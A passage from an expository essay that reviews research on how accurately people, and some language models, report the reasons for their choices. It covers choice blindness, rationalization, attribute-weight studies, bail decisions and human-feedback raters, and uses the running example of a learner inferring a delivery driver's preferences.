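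In the flower-bed example, a driver with a grudge against the owner might likewise explain the crossing with "I was late" one day and "the lane was muddy" another. In the earlier calculation, a driver who wanted the damage had only a 0.1 chance of saying "I was in a hurry". If that chance is instead 0.8, the same as for an indifferent driver, the probabilities after the crossing and the sentence become 0.41 for wanting the flowers crushed, 0.40 for indifference and 0.19 for dislike. The learner would then take a route up to 4 seconds longer to crush flowers.

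A driver whose reason changes from day to day may still be honest, having been late on Monday and avoiding mud on Tuesday. To check for a hidden aim, the learner needs to see a day when the driver has plenty of time and the lane is dry. An honest driver would then usually go round, while one with a grudge must either forgo doing the damage or find a third excuse.

### Why these experiments give no error rate

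These experiments can't supply the error rates a learner needs, because the researchers designed them to produce errors or make errors visible. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. The stockings were identical, the experimenters switched the photographs with a card trick, and people choosing between job candidates have a strong motive to appear fair.

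Many everyday explanations are much easier to get right. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a person who dislikes a stranger because the stranger walked up and hit them. The cause is obvious and plausible, so the person will report it correctly. A driver who crosses a flower bed to escape an angry dog has a similarly obvious reason.

Participants failed to notice at least 74% of the swaps, but that figure doesn't measure how often people's ordinary reasons are false. A swap makes people explain a choice they didn't make, which rarely happens otherwise.

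Errors could also be more common outside the laboratory. Participants usually explained themselves within seconds or minutes, and Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes and people forget what was present. A driver who explains a crossing the next day may have forgotten details or thought of a better story. To estimate the error rate for ordinary demonstrations, researchers would need a sample of ordinary choices whose causes they knew independently. Studies that measure accuracy across many choices come closer to providing such an estimate.

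### Reasons that become true afterwards

People may also come to want what they say they wanted. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalization as inventing the beliefs or desires that would have made a past action rational, and notes that people often then adopt those beliefs or desires. He cites an experiment by Sharot and colleagues (2010), who tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People who believed they had chosen Greece came to like it more, but this liking couldn't have caused their choice because they hadn't made one.

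The effect was very small. Stafford points out that the largest average change in that experiment was about 0.07 on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. In a classic study by Brehm (1956), people made real choices between products they valued about equally, and the change was about 11% of the scale. For example, if a driver's value for a crushed bed can lie between −2 and +2, a shift of 1% of that range would change the detour they'd accept by 0.4 seconds, and 11% would change it by more than 4 seconds.

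Johansson and colleagues also mention unpublished work in which handing people the option they had rejected biased their later choices. These experiments change what people think they chose, so they don't show how much stating a reason adds to the effect.

People can also fail to notice larger shifts in their opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), who recorded high school students' views on using buses to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject in groups of three who had started on the same side, joined by a fourth student who worked for the researchers and argued against them. Most of those originally in favour of busing ended up opposed. When asked to recall their original opinion, and reminded that the researchers still had their answers on file, these students remembered having been, on average, against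 it all along. Similarly, a driver who has argued with the owner about the flowers since the crossing may sincerely report their current attitude as the one that motivated it.

Cushman argues that rationalization can be useful even though it misdescribes the past. Instincts, habits and social norms often lead to sensible behaviour without any reasoning. In his example, an infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, then concludes that heights are dangerous. The infant had no such belief when it pulled back, but the belief is true and will help it later. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction" and compares it to inverse reinforcement learning applied to one's own behaviour.

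If he is right, a learner might benefit from an invented reason, but only where that reason and the real cause lead to the same action. Suppose a driver always slows down at a particular gate because a dog once ran out of it, but has forgotten the dog and says "I slow down to protect the parcels". A learner that believes this will slow down at the gate when it is carrying parcels, which also protects the dog, but will drive past at full speed when its cart is empty.

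A habit can also persist after the conditions that made it sensible have changed. Suppose a driver dislikes crushing a flower bed by 2 units, and got used to crossing it when the detour took 30 seconds, which the driver dislikes by 3 units. Crossing was then better by 1 unit. A new path cuts the detour to 10 seconds, which the driver dislikes by only 1 unit, so crossing is now worse by 1 unit, but the driver keeps doing it. If the driver explains this by saying "I suppose I don't mind about the flowers", and comes to believe it, the learner will copy a mistake and apply it to other gardens. Cushman acknowledges that rationalization sometimes does harm and claims only that it helps on average, but a learner that hears one explanation can't tell whether it is a helpful or a harmful one.

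This makes it harder to check what people say against what they do next. A driver who invents a dislike of crushing flowers and then adopts it will go round the next bed, so the check will confirm a reason that had nothing to do with the original drive. That may not matter if the learner only needs to know what the driver wants now. To find out what the driver intended on a particular drive, the learner should ask before the cart sets off, when there is no crossing to justify, though a driver with a grudge can prepare an excuse in advance.

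## Experiments that measure how accurately people report what mattered to them

Some researchers let people choose freely many times, instead of setting them up to make mistakes. They estimate from the choices how much weight each consideration had, then compare these weights with the ones people say they used.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. Two studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told everyone to pay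 attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to report it.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute when choosing, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and picked the one they had used most. To find out whether they wanted more or less of an attribute, the later studies asked which of two options they would have preferred if the options differed only in that attribute. Participants also read about three shortcuts and said how well each described what they had done.

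Morris and colleagues fitted the weights that best explained each person's 100 choices, using much the same choice rule as inverse reinforcement learning, with attributes in place of features. They also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might look at a single attribute, count several attributes equally and ignore the rest, or note only which option is better on an attribute and not by how much. The third shortcut can be used alone or with either of the other two, which makes six methods, including the textbook one that uses graded weights and graded amounts. The textbook method was the best fit for only 40% of participants.

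Studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted amounts of each feature, which could make a correct report look wrong. Suppose someone cares equally about size, kitchen and quiet, and takes whichever home is better on two of the three. Home A is slightly larger and has a slightly better kitchen, while home B is much quieter, so they take A. Under the weighted-sum assumption, this choice is evidence that quiet counts for little. If the person then says that quiet counted as much as size, they are right, but the researcher marks them wrong. Such errors in the fitted weights would tend to cancel out over many balanced choices, but they can remain if the set of choices is small or lopsided.

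Morris and colleagues tested their program on simulated choosers. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the choosers and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

### How closely the reports matched

The main measure is the correlation between a person's nine fitted weights and nine reported weights, averaged over people.

| | Homes, same set for everyone | Homes, a new set for each person | Films |
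|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average gap between fitted and reported weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who reported the fully correct method (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because someone who chose by size alone could score a perfect correlation just by saying so. About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. The scoring also made high correlations easier to achieve. It apparently combined each person's three kinds of answer according to the method that fitted their choices, so a person who seemed to use one attribute was judged mainly on which attribute they picked. Morris and colleagues say that other ways of analysing the answers gave similar results.

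These correlations are much higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. They were much better at predicting how many people would report the correct method; their average guess was 36%.

Even so, a small error in each weight can matter, because a learner needs to know how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Suppose detours range from 0 to 60 seconds, and a driver puts a weight of 0.6 on saving the full 60 seconds and −0.3 on crushing a bed. Sparing the bed is then worth a detour of 30 seconds. If the driver overstates the size of one weight by 0.13 and understates the other by the same amount, the learner will calculate about 14 seconds or 55, depending on which weight is overstated.

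Accuracy also varied between people, from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of that variation is noise, because a correlation calculated from nine pairs of numbers is imprecise. The method a person used, how well the model fitted and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Morris and colleagues also measured reasoning ability, attention, experience of similar choices and how insightful people considered themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. A learner therefore can't identify trustworthy demonstrators by asking them how well they know themselves, and would have to compare each person's reports with their choices.

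### What an onlooker could tell

If people explain themselves only as an onlooker would, as Nisbett and Wilson suspected, even their accurate reports would give a learner nothing it couldn't get by watching. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited another 600 people as observers and paired each with someone from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw every choice that person had made, clicked on the same options and answered the same questions about them. Observers, unlike the choosers, earned more money the closer their answers came to the fitted results.

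The choosers still did better. Their average correlation was 0.80 for homes, compared with about 0.63 for observers, and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.32. They were also more likely to identify the method correctly.

This gives a learner a reason to ask. The choosers' advantage suggests that people draw on something an onlooker can't get from the behaviour.

A learner can use a correct report even if it doesn't come from direct awareness of how the person chose. Someone might instead remember hunting for a flat last year, or know that small rooms make them miserable. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy between choosers and observers, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser.

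A bigger limitation is that the observers were human and had to keep track of nine attributes over 100 choices in their heads, while the fitting program fitted the weights to the same choices. Because the reports are judged against those fitted weights, the study can't show that a report improves on them. A learner that has seen 100 varied choices by the same person may gain little from asking about weights, but one that has seen only a single drive across a flower bed stands to gain more, provided that a report is more informative than a few extra choices.

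### Comparing a report with fourteen choices

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) gives some idea of how many choices are as informative as one report. In the first study using its method, the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, 239 people chose between three imaginary homes 14 times. They then divided 100% among six attributes, such as commute, size and mortgage, according to how much each had influenced their choices. A day or two later, they repeated both tasks with different homes.

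The weights fitted to people's 14 choices on the first day predicted 83.6% of their choices on the second day, compared with 33% for guessing. The weights people reported when asked once on the first day predicted almost as many, 81.5%.

To make predictions from the reported weights, however, Cash and Oppenheimer used the fitted model to determine which level of each attribute a person liked best, for example whether they wanted a large garden or a small one. Once a learner knows that, even crude weights might predict fairly well. Cash and Oppenheimer also tested the two sets of weights separately, so the figures don't show how much better a learner would do with both.

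The correlation between fitted and reported weights averaged 0.54 on the first day and 0.53 on the second. Another study with 825 people found average correlations between 0.48 and 0.51 for choices of jobs, homes, romantic partners and colleges. The average for pop songs was 0.39.

These figures look worse than those of Morris and colleagues, but they measure something harder. A correlation across one person's nine weights can be fairly high even if the person just recites what most people care about. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and calculated the correlation across people, so people score well only if they know how their weights differ from others'. Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. When the researchers simulated people who chose exactly according to their reported weights, the average correlation was only 0.59 to 0.65.

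The fitted weights were less stable than the reported ones, with an average correlation from one day to the next of 0.47, compared with 0.76 for the reported weights. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of the difference to people applying their preferences inconsistently. So if a driver's report and behaviour disagree, the learner shouldn't assume that it should discard the report.

The two studies have different problems, and each largely avoids the other's. Cash and Oppenheimer modelled everyone as adding up weighted attributes, an assumption that Morris and colleagues criticise. Cash and Oppenheimer warn in turn that making people choose 100 times may tire them into relying on a single attribute, and such a simple rule is easy to report. It is therefore reassuring that both studies found people's reports far better than chance.

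### Reporting a weight of zero

An accurate report of how someone chose can still mislead a learner about what that person wants. Someone who picks homes by size alone can truthfully give kitchens a weight of zero, even though they would prefer a good kitchen to a bad one.

In Merker and colleagues' model, behaviour depends on the attention a person gives each attribute multiplied by that attribute's weight. A report of how much something counted in a choice seems to describe that product, while the learner needs the weight. The question about two options that differ in only one attribute comes closer to measuring the weight, because people can answer it about an attribute they ignored. It also distinguishes an effect the person wanted from one they only tolerated. But the published correlations combine the direction of each weight with its size, so they don't show how accurately people reported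 direction alone.

Another reason for caution is that people can know which features guided their choice even when those features aren't what they enjoy. In the song study, participants chose one of three songs from descriptions of tempo, length, decade and other features, then listened to all three. Excluding ties, only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with about a third expected by chance.

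### The same test on language models

Researchers have given similar tests to language models, which can also be demonstrators. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on choices by 100 fictional characters. Each character had random weights on five attributes of the options, so one might prefer small condos with low ceilings. The training data never included the weights, and the models made choices and reported weights in separate conversations.

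The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Common sense about condos can't explain this, because versions without the training gave reports almost unrelated to those weights. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples. Reports about preferences the models already had improved by a similar amount.

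Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were examining their own decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model that learns to choose in a certain way might also store a fact about its preference, which it can later retrieve without monitoring any decision. A learner could still rely on the model's report as long as the stored fact stayed true, but further training could change how the model chooses without updating its description of itself.

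*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) asked language models for a reason for each choice, which is closer to what a demonstrator would normally give. Models from four families chose between two drugs, policies or software packages described by four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but its most influential attribute matched the named one only 61% of the time.

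Some of these mismatches occurred in near-ties, where two attributes mattered about equally. The mismatch rate fell from 42% in the closest quarter of cases to 11% in the clearest. But other mismatches were real errors. In 314 mismatched cases, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description and asked again. Removing the attribute identified by the fitted model changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the language model had named.

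Newer models may be more accurate. *Worth the Weight* gave the Knowledge of Weights test to language models and 436 people. ChatGPT-4o was less accurate than the people, while ChatGPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate.

### From attribute tables to everyday reasons

People in these experiments saw a list of everything that could matter, both while choosing and while reporting, so they could hardly forget to mention an attribute. An everyday demonstrator instead explains a single act in their own words, and the act's effects occur together. The table lists how these differences could make the demonstrator's report less accurate, and what the studies found.

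| Difference in an everyday demonstration | Why accuracy could fall | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks the person to watch how they choose | They may not notice what they are weighing | Morris and colleagues had no comparison group without this instruction |
| Nobody lists the attributes | The person may leave one out or have no word for it | Morris and colleagues collected free descriptions but did not analyse them |
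| The effects come bundled | The person may credit the wrong one | Partial evidence from films and from ratings of AI answers |
| The report concerns one act | There is no pattern of choices to remember | Freedman and Toni tested this on language models only |
| Time passes before the report | The person may forget or come up with a better story | Untested: Cash and Oppenheimer gave people new choices on the second day |
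| The truth may be embarrassing | The person may hide it or avoid noticing it | Untested: the choices gave people little to hide |

The lower accuracy for films might be due to the problem with bundled effects. The study used real films, and a film with a good plot presumably tends to have good dialogue too. A viewer could then easily confuse the two when explaining a choice. However, the fitting program would also separate them less reliably, which lowers the correlation even if the viewer is right. The film study differed from the home studies in other ways, so it can't show that bundling was responsible.

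Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, directly studied features that occur together. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. The same people then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Nobody had varied the answers' features independently, so a longer answer might also contain more facts and headings.

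Whether people's priorities matched their scores depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. They first used features that a computer can count. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words to measure how informative an answer was. People who gave a quality higher priority rewarded its countable feature by an average of only 0.09 points more on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. The researchers then measured each quality by other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, the difference was 0.93 points, which was clearly not chance.

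A mismatch between a person's report and their behaviour can come from the features the learner uses to measure behaviour rather than from poor self-knowledge. For example, a driver who says "I try not to make a mess" may be right. A learner that measures mess by counting crushed flowers could still classify the statement as false, because the driver meant mud on the path.

People's written feedback gave some evidence about length, which the survey did not cover even though length had the strongest association with scores of any feature the researchers measured. Some people asked for shorter answers, and those who did so in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But a request for a shorter answer showed no detectable relation to the weight on length in the conversation it referred to. About four answers per conversation is very little data for estimating that weight,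 and a learner given one reason for one drive has even less.

People in that survey stated general priorities before seeing any answers, so their statements are a weaker test of reasons than the reports about homes and films. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave for preferring particular answers also reflected the qualities they perceived more than the features a computer could count.

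## Stated reasons compared with records of real decisions

Researchers can study a driver's records from years of parcel deliveries instead of setting up an experiment. They note the circumstances of each delivery, such as the weather and the length of the detour, fit a model that predicts when the driver crossed a flower bed, and compare the fitted weights with the driver's stated reasons. The records cover ordinary decisions with real consequences, not choices designed to trick people. But researchers can't make the circumstances vary independently, as they could in an experiment, so a mismatch between the weights and the stated reasons is hard to interpret.

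### Bail decisions

Magistrates in England decide whether a defendant should await trial free without conditions, free under conditions such as a curfew, or in custody. The Bail Act 1976 requires them to consider factors including the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and community ties, and the strength of the evidence.

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested two models of bail decisions in two courts. In both courts, a simple rule predicted the decisions better than a more complex model based on the principles of due process. Dhami concluded that the courts were "passing the buck", because they relied on what the police, prosecution and previous bench of magistrates had decided.

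A rule of this kind checks one fact at a time and stops at the first ground for a restriction. For example, a court might first check whether the prosecution opposes bail. If it does, the court imposes conditions or custody without considering anything else. If it doesn't, the court checks what the previous bench decided, then what the police decided, and grants unconditional bail if none of them wanted a restriction.

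Dhami's doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, covers both individual magistrates' decisions on hypothetical cases and benches' decisions on real ones. In the thesis, the simple rule did better than two models that add up weighted considerations. Magistrates generally decided quickly, and some granted unconditional bail when information was missing.

If Dhami is right, the courts departed from what the law expects, but that doesn't mean the magistrates misreported their reasons. If the simple rule describes how a particular magistrate decides, "I go by what the prosecution wants" would be an accurate report from that magistrate, and "I weigh everything I hear" would be wrong. In the real cases, though, the rule describes the decisions of whole courts, so it may not describe any particular member of a bench.

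Magistrates' inconsistency also limits how well any account could fit their decisions. Dhami gave more than 80 magistrates 27 hypothetical cases, plus duplicates of seven of them with only the name changed. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, only a third were consistent, although they were highly confident in their decisions. If every magistrate had the same chance of repeating each decision, that chance would be about 85%, since 0.85 to the power of seven is roughly a third. For a yes-or-no decision, a magistrate would then make the more usual choice about 92% of the time, and so could describe their policy perfectly and still seem to contradict it in about one case in twelve.

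Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, did not reproduce Dhami's result. They used 639 case files from traffic courts, let each model select the best number of considerations, and tested the models on files that had not been used to fit them. The simple rule did not outperform the other models. Sentencing a traffic offender is a different task from granting bail, so both results could be right. Bail has received little further study. Dhami and van den Brink, in *A multi-disciplinary and comparative approach to evaluating pre-trial detention decisions*, call decisions in court "relatively underexplored".

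The two kinds of model can also make identical predictions. Suppose a court gives one point for each of three earlier decisions that went against the defendant, and imposes a restriction if the total is at least one. This weighted sum always gives the same result as checking the decisions one by one and imposing a restriction at the first that went against the defendant. So even if a model predicts every case, we can't tell from its predictions whether the magistrates added considerations up or stopped at the first one that worried them.

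### When one consideration stands in for another

Suppose a driver crosses a flower bed whenever they are late, and only then. Rain slows the traffic, so the driver is late on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. If the records include the weather but not whether the driver was late, a model fitted to them will give rain a large weight. The driver may then say "The rain has nothing to do with it". They are right that rain isn't their reason for crossing, since it only helps to make them late, even though their denial resembles that of the shoppers who said the position of the stockings hadn't influenced them. A learner that relied on the model instead of the driver's statement would cross the flower bed on a wet day even with plenty of time to spare.

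Adding lateness to the records solves the problem only if the records are accurate. Suppose they are wrong about lateness on one day in ten, whatever the weather. On days marked "late", the driver crossed 97% of the time in wet weather but only 50% in dry weather, because half the dry days marked "late" are mistakes. Rain still seems to matter a great deal, even though the model now includes lateness, the driver's true reason.

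The prosecution's request for custody could likewise be a proxy for something else. Dhami partly addresses this by reporting that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, which counts against the request merely reflecting, say, the seriousness of the charge. But a prosecutor may tell the court something that no coding scheme captures, and the magistrates may respond to that. Prosecutors may also decide not to oppose bail when they expect the court to grant it, in which case their requests would predict the court's decisions without influencing them.

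### Raters who explain their choices

Companies train language models partly on people's choices between answers, and some records of these choices include the rater's reason. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares such reasons with the answers in Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters compare four answers from the same language model.

Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two answers using 32 features, of which about four apply to each pair. GPT-5, a language model, then described each feature in words, such as "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options". Neither step used the raters' explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the rater's explanation mentioned any feature on which the two answers differed. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the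 researchers substituted four random features that did not apply to the pair.

The second figure shows how easily a vague explanation can match by accident. Suppose some explanations really refer to one of the pair's features and the rest match only as often as they would by chance. The share that really refer to a feature is then

(0.604 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.41

Even these explanations may not give the reason for the choice. A match shows only that the rater mentioned a real difference between the answers, not that it affected the choice. A rater might pick an answer for its confident tone, then look through it for a more respectable reason and mention its practical suggestions. Similarly, people in the choice blindness experiments could accurately describe the photograph in their hand, although they had not chosen it.

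The lack of a match also doesn't show that an explanation is false. One rater preferred an answer because it was "the most structured" outline for a 20-minute plot. The network's main feature for that answer was a focus on time management, so GPT-5 found no match, although dividing the plot into timed parts is a way of structuring it. Another rater liked an answer for making clear that the design program Sketch runs only on iOS. The answer had said macOS, but the explanation still refers to a specific piece of information that 32 general features could hardly cover.

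The features also leave much of the raters' behaviour unexplained. The features predicted choices in Community Alignment with a score of 0.687, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.769. A rater's explanation that mentions none of the features may therefore still identify something that influenced the choice.

Weights averaged across raters can also make an accurate report look false. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 48 percentage points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. If one of those raters says "I like paragraphs", the statement can be tested fairly only against that rater's own choices.

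### Better reasons than the weights suggest

A stated reason could sometimes correct a misleading weight. Emphasising environmental sustainability reduced an answer's predicted chance of winning in Community Alignment by 34 percentage points, after allowing for length. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions people had asked. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

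A rater who wrote "It went off the subject" would have explained the choice better than the fitted weight does. A reward model trained only on the choices might learn to penalise mentions of sustainability, even in answers to questions about the environment. Training on the explanation too would help it learn to penalise irrelevance instead.

Some strong predictors of a choice could hardly be anyone's reason for it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 different selections from each of two datasets to compare how well the models judged a pair of answers when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the strongest determinant was which language model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but could apparently distinguish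 their styles. If a rater says "This one was clearer", the identity of the language model may predict the choice only because some language models write more clearly than others.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people came almost entirely from a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or the topics they discussed, and think the difference in recruitment is the more likely explanation. But the records alone can't separate the effect of recruitment from that of education.

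### Confident answers

A rater can also know what they want but misjudge which answer provides it. In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to respond either cautiously or authoritatively, and did not show the raters these instructions. The raters, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors in the answers. Hosking and colleagues checked a smaller set themselves.

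| Instruction to the language model | Answers that raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong | Raters' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found the most in them. The researchers concede that their own judgments are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also affected more than tone, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But these differences can't easily explain why the gap between raters and researchers was so much larger for authoritative answers.

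Suppose a rater says "I chose this answer because it was more accurate", when its confident tone had made it seem accurate. The rater may still have wanted accuracy and been wrong only about whether this answer provided it. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, so a model fitted to those scores would probably reward a confident tone. A learner that copied the weight the model gave to tone would produce confident answers whether or not they were true, whereas one that took the rater's stated reason as its goal would try to get the facts right.

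Another rater might enjoy confident prose and mention accuracy because it sounds like a better reason. Both raters would leave the same record. One way to tell them apart would be to point out the error and see whether each still prefers the answer.

A low fitted weight is open to a similar doubt. Hosking and colleagues had one group of people mark ten types of error while another group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The scorers may have cared little about facts, or they may have cared but missed the errors. As with a driver who never saw the flowers, asking "Would you have minded if you had known?" would help to settle which.

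People also struggle to judge one quality separately from the rest. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though an irrelevant answer can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first, which then influences how they judge each error. They also doubt that asking raters to justify their scores would fully reveal their biases.

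Asking people for their reasons beforehand may change what they decide. Overall scores were more closely related to the listed errors when the scorers had just checked for those errors themselves. Similarly, a driver who has to say how they feel about flowers before setting off may take more care to avoid them. Their answer would then match that drive, but it might not explain how they drive on other days.

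More recent evidence suggests that people's preference for confident answers depends on the setting. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an older set of choices between AI answers. On Reddit, a definitive answer raised that chance by 8 points. In PRISM, where people discussed contentious subjects, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points. A rater who says "I like a straight answer" after asking for practical advice may not want one in a conversation about religion.

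### Records and laboratory experiments

Records and laboratory experiments have nearly opposite weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson used identical stockings, so quality could not explain why people favoured one end of the row, but few everyday choices are between identical items. Court files and ratings come from more ordinary decisions, but so many things differ between cases that researchers can rarely be sure which of them mattered. The study of confident answers falls in between, because the researchers deliberately changed the tone but the raters did a fairly normal job.

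A stated reason can disagree with a fitted model and still be true, because the model may give weight to a proxy for the real reason or describe the average person instead of the one who gave the reason. The share of reasons that disagree with the model therefore can't be taken as the share that are false.

A stated reason can also mislead when it matches the records. A driver with a grudge against a homeowner might cross the owner's flower bed only when late, because lateness provides an excuse. Years of records would then fit "I cross when I'm late" perfectly. The grudge might become apparent only if the house were sold and the driver started going round the flower bed even when late.
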